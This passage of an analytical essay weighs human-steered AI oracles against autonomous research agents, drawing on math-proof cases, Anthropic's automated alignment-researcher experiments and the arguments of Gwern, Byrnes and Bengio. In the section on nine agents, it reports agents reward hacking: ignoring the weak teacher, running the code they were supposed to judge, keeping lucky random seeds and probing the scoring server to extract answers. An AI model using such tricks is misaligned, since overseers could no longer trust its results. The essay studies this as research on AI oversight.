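| Nesterov's method | Filtering ideas; solving an easier version first | About 12 hours over 3 days |
| Riemann hypothesis | The overall approach and a key substitute technique | About 6 weeks |
| Knuth's puzzle, odd sizes | Restarts and reminders; the final proof | About 1 hour |
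| Zeros of the zeta function | The problem, and guidance of unclear extent | 1.5 days |
| Cheapest network | Verifying and simplifying | – |
| Unit distances | Verifying | – |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | Building the system; verifying | Proof found on day 3 |
| 3-SAT | None in finding the core algorithm | – |

Neither guided nor autonomous projects were clearly faster. The slowest project was guided, but it was also by far the most ambitious, and the guided work on Nesterov's method took no more days than the Aaronson-Ambainis run. Most accounts omit the amount of machine work, which could differ enormously. Mynet's *Türk matematikçi Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann hipotezini çözdüğünü duyurdu* mentions that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If all of them ran throughout, that is a century of machine time in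 less than four days. A person with one chat window could match that only by needing far fewer attempts.

### Nine agents and two researchers

Anthropic has run experiments in which people and agents worked on the same research problem. The first, in April 2026, was about weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. This matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In this experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, the teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student model had four billion. The main task was to tell which of two chat replies people would prefer.

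The score is called performance gap recovered:

(student taught by the weak model − weak model) / (student taught with correct answers − weak model).

For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, a student that reaches 70% when taught only by the weak model scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97. Each agent had its own workspace, where it could propose ideas, write code and train models. The agents shared findings on a forum and could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

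In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), people directed the agents once, by giving each a different, deliberately vague starting point. Examples included using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these nine short suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and did less well, reaching almost triple the researchers' score. The suggestions therefore accounted for a sizeable part of the result.

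The agents did worse with more detailed direction. When Wen and colleagues prescribed a fixed sequence of proposing, planning, coding and testing, the agents rushed into full experiments instead of first trying a small test of the idea. Starting from a large pool of specific ideas also led to much worse results. Claude had generated that pool, not an expert, so this result is not evidence against detailed human guidance. Both findings come from development runs that the team did not repeat at full scale. They suggest that a plan fixed in advance can do harm, but a person revising the plan after every answer is a different kind of guidance.

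The agents also engaged in reward hacking, which means raising the score without solving the problem. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some trained with many random starting values and kept the luckiest result. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they blocked one trick, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

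The best method, which had scored 0.97, worked on other tasks to some extent, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both say this was the best method, but according to the full report it was a different one, which had scored 0.78. The best method may therefore never have been tested in production.

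### Why this was not a test of steering

The large gap between 0.23 and 0.97 doesn't measure how a person guiding an oracle compares with autonomous search, because no group asked Claude for ideas and chose among them. The two researchers adjusted existing methods by hand. The agents also started where the researchers had stopped, with working code for the four older methods.

If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. The cost was probably similar, however. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in a later experiment, 112 hours would cost $16,800. So the agents did much better for roughly the same money and in slightly less time. This is an advantage on all three measures of competitiveness, provided the score measures the right thing.

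That condition is doubtful here because the agents could submit without limit and so could tune their methods to the test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. The team had also picked a problem with a single number to improve. Anthropic calls the problem "unusually well-suited to automation".

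A cleaner experiment would have added a third group, in which the same two researchers directed Claude Opus 4.6 with the same computing budget. The researchers would have completed fewer rounds than the agents, but might have noticed sooner that a method was exploiting a quirk of the data.

### Starting from a human idea

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner dated 28 August 2026, came closer. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed could train the model for about half an hour on one processor. Methods were scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result they closed, averaged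 over several tests. A method got no credit if any one test failed to improve.

The study recruited 28 safety researchers who had each published on one of these behaviours. They had up to eight hours to write down a method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 methods. Chen and colleagues rightly do not treat this as a direct comparison, since the researchers had no results to guide a search.

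The more informative part of the study used human ideas as starting points. In 30 runs, an agent received one researcher's idea and was told to implement it faithfully, then improve it, and to drop it only if something else clearly worked better. In 30 otherwise identical runs, the agent chose its own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either.

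The comparison isolates what an expert's suggestion adds, because only the source of the opening idea differed. The result is evidence against the hope that such a suggestion will give a strong agent a lasting advantage. It is much weaker evidence about steering, since the expert contributed only once, before there were any results to react to. A person guiding an oracle is supposed to be useful in later rounds, when many answers have come back and some of them look odd.

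The result also seems to conflict with the April experiment, in which different starting points helped so much. One likely reason is that the August agents began by reading a survey of earlier research compiled by four other agents. In a single run on sycophancy without that survey, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Human ideas may therefore have mattered in both groups, but arrived through published papers instead of a person guiding the agents. The agents followed that literature closely, and on sycophancy 98% of their methods were versions of one published technique.

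The agents may have cheated less often than in April, or the researchers may have designed the tests better. A monitoring model flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had rerun the same method to try for a lucky score, and none of the 39 was reported as a result. The methods also held up on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

In a test on a production model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The best set closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model after its full training. The 65% may be somewhat too high because this test, unlike the main experiment, measured success with the same automated audit that the agent was trying to improve scores on.

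### The attempts that nobody reports

Published successes are a poor guide to how often either approach works. Suppose a company runs its agents on 500 open problems and solves five, while ten mathematicians each guide a model on one problem and two succeed. The public sees five unguided successes and two guided ones, although the unguided attempts succeeded 1% of the time and the guided ones 20%. The company may still have the better method if its failed runs cost little, but readers can't tell that from the successes alone.

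The guided cases also have a selection effect, because people choose problems they expect to be able to solve. Ryu picked his problem because he suspected it had a short proof. Alpöge had thought about the Riemann hypothesis for most of his life. Their judgement about which problem to attempt, and when, is part of their contribution, but it makes their success rate higher than it would be on problems assigned to them.

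Researchers sometimes publish failures. Knuth reported that the model failed on even sizes, and Jang and Ryu reported the error in their side result. Choosing problems before anyone tries them is a more systematic way to reveal failures, because readers can count the problems left unsolved. OpenAI attempted one such set of research problems, First Proof, with a model that was still in training. The company estimated that the model solved two problems over the first weekend and at least three more as training continued. Automated researchers could also help because they record every failed idea by default. Wen and colleagues suggest using these logs to help later researchers avoid the same mistakes.

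How people describe their own involvement is another source of bias. An AI company benefits when its model appears to have worked alone, and Scientific American notes that OpenAI timed its cycle double cover proof to the release of the model that found it. The main accounts of Ryu's evenings come from the company whose model he used and which he later joined. Johannes Schmitt, a Swiss mathematician, tried to show the division of labour in a paper by labelling every paragraph as human or AI-written, with links to the prompts. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* points out that this still leaves it unclear how to count the person who wrote the prompt and chose which output to keep. Complete logs of prompts and answers would help more than labels, because someone could then remove one human instruction at a time and see whether the model still reached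 the result.

### Where a machine can check the answer

Nearly all of these successes come from fields where a program can check whether an answer is right, so checking can replace much of the human guidance. In Knuth's puzzle, the model could test each rule on small cubes within seconds, and Anthropic's agents got a score for every method.

The Riemann proof was checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code, and two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day. A conventional text would have been useless for checking the proof, because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading it at two minutes a page, eight hours a day, would take almost three years.

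Disproofs by example can be even easier to check. In July 2026 Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra, that Anthropic's model Fable had found. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg told Mashable, as quoted in The Week, that this was exactly what he would expect AI to do, since there are too many formulas for people to check but not for machines. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), wrote that the counterexample was very quick to verify but that it was highly unlikely brute force could have found it. If Tao is right, easy checking made the search possible, but finding the counterexample took more than testing large numbers of formulas.

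Mathematicians also want more than a correct proof. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that someone who has worked through an ordinary paper should end up with a deep understanding of why the result is true, and that he did not yet understand the Riemann proof himself. Someone who steers a search, as Ryu did, has to understand most of it along the way. After a mostly unguided search, people still have to do that work, and it may take them longer than the search took the machine. This is a disadvantage of autonomous search when the goal is understanding, but it hardly matters when people only need to know that a theorem is true or to run an algorithm.

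Much research has no equivalent of Lean or a scoring server, and an agent that optimises a substitute measure may exploit it, as the April agents did. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to problems that public tests or automated audits can measure. Human judgement may well be worth more on other problems, but that is an inference from how the agents fail, because none of these cases compared a person using an oracle with an agent on a problem that only people can judge.

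## The pressure to remove people from the loop

Someone who chooses an AI's next question well can save it a lot of work. Her employer may still remove her if the delay outweighs the benefit of her choices, or if it expects a rival to stop waiting for people first. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, later revised) makes the best-known version of this argument, which has four premises.

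1. As the other steps of a process get faster, the slowest step takes up more of the total time, and that step is usually the person.
2. The gain from removing her therefore grows as the AI improves, until it is worth replacing her even with an AI that is worse at her job in many respects.
3. Some people will make the replacement, and in a market or a war they will beat those who don't.
4. An AI that chooses what to compute and which data to learn from also gets better at answering questions, so agents beat tools even at giving advice.

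Gwern concludes that people will prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse.

The first premise is Amdahl's law, which is hard to dispute when the machine's own steps are short. The second also depends on the consequences of a mistake. Suppose a task needs 50 right decisions in a row, and the model takes 5 seconds to answer after each. A person takes a minute per decision and is right 95% of the time, while a program decides instantly and is right 90% of the time. A single attempt succeeds 7.7% of the time with the person and 0.5% with the program. But the program can make 13 attempts in the time the person makes one, which gives it a 6.5% chance of at least one success. With a second computer, the program is more likely to succeed than the person. This works only if someone can recognise the successful attempt and the failures do no harm.

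### Trading and drones

High-frequency trading programs buy and sell within a tiny fraction of a second. Gwern imagines a firm where a person accounts for half of the delay in each decision. Speeding up everything else could then at most double the program's speed, and that limit would be a crippling disadvantage. A real person would slow the program far more. If the program takes a thousandth of a second and the person takes a whole second, removing the person makes each decision about 1,000 times as fast.

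Removing people also creates risk. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty software. Gwern finds this unsurprising, because a firm of this kind could not keep many people in its loops and stay profitable, and without them it is hard to find a fault before the losses mount. Firms took that risk to keep up with one another, which supports the premise about rivals.

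Trading is a poor guide to deep problems, though, because each trade involves few dependent steps and most theorems are not urgent. Researchers who delay may still lose the credit. Anthropic found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm only ten days before OpenAI published a rival one. If human guidance had taken two more weeks, Anthropic could not have claimed to have found one first.

A shortage of people, as well as time, made military drones hard to oversee. According to Gwern, the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough drone pilots, and operational pressure was slowly reducing their role to approving decisions without real scrutiny. The military had insisted it would never use fully autonomous drones, but by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could audit only afterwards. This account is several years old and relies largely on press reports.

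More recent remarks suggest that the pressure has continued. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS in February 2026 that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons to defend themselves if adversaries deploy them first. But he has refused to let the military use Anthropic's existing models in such weapons, by his account at some risk to the company's future. A supplier can therefore resist the pressure for a while, though by his own argument Amodei might give way once an enemy has such weapons.

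### What keeps people in

Gwern concedes that unusual situations, regulation, fear of rare disasters and the danger of many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, despite continued pressure to remove people from the loop.

Airliners still carry pilots, although autopilots do much of the flying. Gwern points out that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, and doubts that pilots make flying safer overall. The accident figures are weak evidence for this view. If automatic systems handle the routine parts well, most of the remaining accidents will happen during the parts that people handle. The figures also leave out the crashes that pilots prevented. An airline that removed its pilots would save on wages, but it would have to persuade regulators, insurers and passengers to accept the change.

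In medicine, slow outside processes help keep people in the loop, as they did for the biologist who had to wait for her cells to grow. If a company takes a month to decide which of an oracle's suggested drugs to test, and the trials take six years, even a slightly better choice is worth far more than saving the month.

Some laws require human involvement, but they rarely require steering. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and taking effect in stages, covers high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Developers must design systems for these uses so that a person can understand their output, override it and stop the system. The Act exempts AI made solely for scientific research. The EU's data protection law, in force since 2018, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. A US Defense Department directive,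 revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every shot.

A company could satisfy rules like these by having someone watch a screen with a stop button, which would let that person approve the system's work but not steer it. A law that protected steering would have to specify who chooses the next step, and an inspector would probably struggle to check whether that person had really thought about the choice.

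### Whether agents also give better answers

The fourth premise matters most for oracles, because it implies that an agent would outperform an oracle even if speed did not matter. Gwern argues that a learning system benefits from making choices at every level: which part of an input to study, how long to compute, which examples to train on, how to design its own network, and which experiments to run next.

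The benefit can be large. Suppose a chemist wants to know, to within a degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a reaction begins. She needs about 1,000 measurements if she picks temperatures at random, but only ten if she halves the remaining range each time, as in the earlier search for a name. In general, halving reduces the number of measurements from roughly 1/ε to the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the error she will accept as a fraction of the range.

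This is a strong argument for choosing each step based on the last result, but here the chemist makes those choices. Gwern's premise rules her out only when there are too many choices for a person to make, or they come too fast. A person can choose ten experiments, but can't pick each of the millions of examples that train a network or decide how much attention a model gives to every word.

Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always act as a tool by only communicating, so it should match the tool when other actions are useless and beat it when they help. The proof assumes, as Gwern acknowledges, that the agent has learned when not to act, and it leaves out the risk that the agent acts harmfully.

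The premise also helps the oracle's defenders. If an agent can act as a tool, people can train a system by letting it act and then use it only to answer questions. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, and became superhuman only after playing against itself. The finished program could still have recommended moves to a human player and let her decide. The premise therefore gives good reason to train AI through action, but much less reason to let the trained system run unattended.

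The exception is a system that has to keep acting to learn, such as a robot that improves its grip by picking things up. A person could approve each attempt, but the robot would learn slowly. Training through action also weakens the safety case for the resulting oracle, because a system that learned by pursuing rewards may have acquired goals of its own.

### What users of coding agents do

How people use coding agents provides some evidence of whether they actually give up control. Anthropic's February 2026 study measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The table shows how the length of these turns changed and how often Anthropic's own staff intervened.

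| Measure | Start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds | Under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 45 seconds |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

The longest turns grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that users were giving the model more of the freedom it could already handle, though they may also have been trying more ambitious projects. The longest turns then fell part of the way back, to about 42 minutes by mid-February. The number of users had doubled since January, and many people had returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. The typical turn hardly changed, so the data do not show that users in general were letting the model work alone for longer.

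Experienced users approve everything automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt more turns (9% compared with 5%). This may mean they still supervise the model, but in a different way. The figures for Anthropic's staff fit this view, because their success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while their interventions fell. They may have had less to correct.

The same numbers are also consistent with a loss of supervision. If an experienced user's turns contain twice as many actions as a beginner's, interrupting 9% of those turns means fewer interruptions per action than the beginner's 5%. Interruptions also aren't always corrections. People supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, but in 17% they stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone. To distinguish the two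 interpretations, researchers would have to count how many of the model's bad decisions each group catches.

Human involvement was also lower on harder tasks. Among requests from other companies' software, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Approving every step is less practical when a task has many steps, but an early mistake in such a task can also affect more of the later work. Overall, 73% of actions appeared to have a person in the loop, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications and could not see checks people made elsewhere.

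Anthropic's June 2026 study has later data, running to April. Each prompt led to about eight actions when users made over 80% of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the decisions about what to do. Each turn produced 2,400 words on average, which would take an average reader ten minutes, so many users must have skipped a lot. The study excludes sessions that run without a person present, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. If users moved their routine work into such sessions, the remaining ones could look well supervised while human control declined overall.

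It also matters who writes the list of options. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux of the research organisation RAND describes "agenda control", in which people still vote or decide but an AI determines which options they see. When Claude Code stops by itself, it offers the user a choice between approaches 35% of the time. The user still decides, but may never think of the best approach if it isn't listed. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how wide the AI's authority is. Claude Code's interruption rate is a rough version of the first of these measures.

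### Byrnes's defence of oracles

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* that competition need not rule out oracles. He gave five reasons, with low confidence, and assumed that someone had already worked out how to make an oracle that answers honestly and does not manipulate people.

If the first oracle is too weak, people can bootstrap by asking it how to build a stronger one or how to design a safe agent. A commenter replied that an oracle able to answer such questions would already be very powerful, so building it would be the hard part. Rivals could also progress faster by using agents to improve agents. If people with an oracle make their systems 8% better each month and a rival with agents manages 10%, the rival is about 55% ahead after two years. Bootstrapping improves oracles, but it closes the gap only if human guidance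 makes each step more productive.

Whatever safe system people build, someone will be able to build a stronger and less safe one, so society will have to agree to stop somewhere. Byrnes thought it might as well stop at oracles, which could already provide most of the benefits. The commenter doubted that any such stopping point would last, because an unrestricted agent would essentially always outperform a person with an oracle.

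A rogue employee could easily change an agent so that it no longer asked permission. Turning an oracle into an agent should take more work, though Byrnes admitted that this technical barrier might be low or absent. It is very low for language models, because a short program that feeds a model's answers back into it is enough to make it an agent.

Byrnes proposed a bright-line rule that general-purpose AI should do nothing except "output pixels onto a screen". Outside auditors might be able to check compliance with this rule, whereas nobody could agree on how much independence is too much for an agent. He would still allow narrow robots and automated systems.

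Oracles may only need to work until better ideas replace current thinking about AI. Byrnes called this argument a cop-out but thought it was partly true.

The bright-line rule is the most important of these for steering and drew the most practical objections. One commenter pointed out that people can technically remain in the loop without making much difference. A government or company that has gained from each upgrade will also insist that the next one is still narrow AI, especially if stopping would help a competitor. Another commenter thought regulators would have to control computer chips, since only a few factories make them and large computing centres use a lot of electricity.

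An auditor could check whether the oracle's computer has a network connection, but that would not be enough. The user could point a camera at the screen and have a second program read each answer and type the next question, while the oracle still only produced pixels. To protect human steering, the rule would have to cover what users do with the output, which is much harder to inspect.

Byrnes conceded that his argument fails if an agreement to stop at oracles and an agreement to stop at safe agents are both impossible. In 2022 he added a note that the post was old, contained some errors and certainly did not reflect his current thinking. The note is a reason not to cite him as a current supporter of the argument, but it doesn't refute any of the five reasons, because it doesn't identify the errors.

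### A predictor that can also run an agent

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has developed a more detailed alternative, the truth-estimating Scientist AI mentioned earlier. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes using it to help scientists, block dangerous actions by other AIs and design safer successors. The paper accepts much of Gwern's economic argument. It predicts that competition between companies and between countries will favour more autonomous systems, and presents global coordination as the only way out. It suggests that people might find it easier to agree on rules if they could get most of AI's benefits safely.

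*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind a proposed AI system. Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write, including their goals and lies. The proposed system would instead learn from records that distinguish "someone claimed this" from "this is true", and its training would never reward it for the effects of its answers. A separate program would decide whether to release each answer by comparing the predicted odds of harm with and without its release. If releasing an answer would raise the chance of some harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the odds would rise about tenfold, and a program that allowed only a smaller increase would withhold it.

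Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to understate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few possible predictors do this by accident, and training does not push them towards it. The proof does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. The paper lists requirements for labelling the training records but does not give a finished method, and the assumptions may be hard to meet in a real system.

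The safety argument also does not require a person to choose the questions. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio said he could have communicated his position on agency better. He had emphasised predictors without goals, but there is demand for agents. His next step after the safety filter is therefore an agent based on the same predictor. A program would query the predictor for how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal while meeting a safety goal, and use those probabilities to choose an action.

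This approach would remove people from the loop, which answers the objection that they are too slow. Safety would depend on the predictor's honesty and the program's rules, not on a person reading each answer. If it works, people who want safe AI would have much less reason to accept the delays of human steering. But if the predictor is wrong about what counts as harm, nobody would be reading the intermediate answers to catch the mistake.

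Scientist AI would also take longer to put into use than steering, because it needs a newly trained model, while anyone can question an existing one by hand. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, had raised about $35 million by April 2026 and would need billions to train a frontier model. Bengio thinks the design could be more capable than present systems as well as more honest. Wiblin doubted this because, if it were true, companies would presumably be investing more in it. Bengio replied that companies hadn't yet seen the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small changes to their current methods.

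### Advice against action

Even a perfectly honest oracle may be at a disadvantage in a direct conflict. If one army's AI tells a soldier where to aim and the other army's AI aims and fires by itself, the second will usually shoot first. A business could have a similar advantage if AI ran all of its operations while a competitor's managers were still reading their AI's advice. In both cases, the advising AI may be just as intelligent as the acting one and still lose, because people take time to carry out its advice.

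The objection to keeping people in the loop is strongest when each side has to respond to the other's latest move. A person who takes a minute to answer may make a good decision about a situation that has already changed.

Reacting quickly doesn't always require a general-purpose agent. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can automatically detect and fire at an incoming missile. Byrnes's rule would permit narrow machines like this, so a country could automate its fastest defences and keep people in charge of strategy, where decisions take days. This arrangement would fail if the enemy's strategy also began to change faster than people could follow.

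OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* applies the argument to a whole economy. The essay gives the personal views of Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He imagines a company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts, allocates money and manufactures, all better than people assisted by AI can. If human involvement only slowed the company down, its managers and owners would have a powerful incentive to hand over control. Ball is warning against this outcome, but some business advice already recommends a step towards it. According to MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks with AI*, Paul Cheek's book argues that companies fall behind by keeping people in decisions that AI can make more efficiently.

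Both arguments assume that the person's contribution doesn't make up for the delay. That was roughly true in the last big freestyle chess tournament, but not when people gave instructions for copying a picture. Where people still improve the result, a company that removes them too early will also fall behind its competitors.

### Three standards for being good enough

Much of the disagreement comes from people using different standards of competitiveness. The table separates three of them.

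| Standard | What a person with an oracle has to achieve | When she fails |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | The quality, speed and cost of the best autonomous system | An agent is clearly better on any measure that matters |
| Sufficient for the purpose | A good enough result before the deadline, at a bearable cost | The result is too weak, too late or too expensive, even if no agent exists |
| Sufficient with rivals restrained | A good enough result while rules or agreements limit what others do | The limits are too weak, or an important rival ignores them |

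In the earlier example of 100 turns of 45 minutes each, a scaffold finished in slightly over three days, and a person working office hours finished on the morning of the tenth day. That is soon enough if she needs the answer for a meeting next month. But if a competitor will patent the same discovery on day five, she will be too late unless something holds the competitor back.

Gwern's argument is mainly about matching rivals. It doesn't show that oracles are useless for people who have no rival, or whose rival is also waiting for a laboratory. Byrnes's case for a bright-line rule concerns rivals who are restrained, so evidence that agents are faster doesn't refute it. But such evidence does mean that people who obey the rule give up more, which makes the rule harder to maintain.

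If a rival slows down, a careful project has more time to let people steer. Suppose the careful project could finish in seven months using agents, and its nearest rival needs ten. The project can let people steer and still finish first if steering makes the work take less than 10/7, or about 1.4, times as long. If an agreement slows the rival so that it needs 20 months, the limit rises to about 2.9 times. Even that limit is far too low for work in which each answer takes 5 seconds and each human reply takes a minute, unless the person also saves many rounds. With 45-minute answers, the project would stay well within the limit, provided someone is there to reply at night.

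Such restraint was under discussion in late 2026, but mostly as a limit on how fast companies improve their models. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that Amodei called for slower capability gains so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed, and after security incidents his company paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide slowdown, and President Trump's administration prioritized staying ahead of China. It was also doubtful whether an American slowdown would be credible if China did not accept similar limits.

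Slower progress gives people more time to steer, but it doesn't stop anyone from running today's models in automatic loops. Restricting those loops would be more intrusive than slowing progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thinks very capable AI could in theory remain a "mere tool", but that competition makes this almost impossible without measures that nobody involved will like. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical account of the lecture behind Ball's essay, says Ball suggested restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. He preferred incentives and agreements to direct regulation, which he feared would drive development underground.

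### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of the main AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should give up. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars, which is that once a machine is demonstrably better at preventing deaths, more people die if a human has to make the decision. Amodei had told The New York Times in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

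Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei replied on 25 November that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In his post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that AI must remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, even if government by AI would be more efficient. Axios stood by Mills's article, which it had published.

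Amodei distinguished governing society from completing a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. His view on automating tasks was mixed, and he thought other companies shared it, since they all sell products that automate more and more work. He accused some rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without changing their products. Castro also thinks the leaders may be closer to each other in practice than their rhetoric suggests.

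Steering a research project counts as a task under Amodei's distinction. None of the leaders proposed that people should choose every step of a proof or a drug design, and an executive can sincerely defend human control of society while selling an agent that runs for hours. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that companies will keep people in the inner loop, whichever side wins.

Amodei made an important exception for AI that builds its own successors. He wrote that AI might improve faster than people could control if it did this too autonomously, and that Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to do so without "meaningful human supervision or understanding". The incentive to remove people may also be strongest here, because a faster loop produces a better model for the next round. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes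 that he did not say how much autonomy would be too much. It also quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, according to which each new Claude directly speeds up the development of the next, and Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. That figure does not show how much people still direct the work, because it would be the same whether engineers chose every goal and studied every change or approved changes they barely read.
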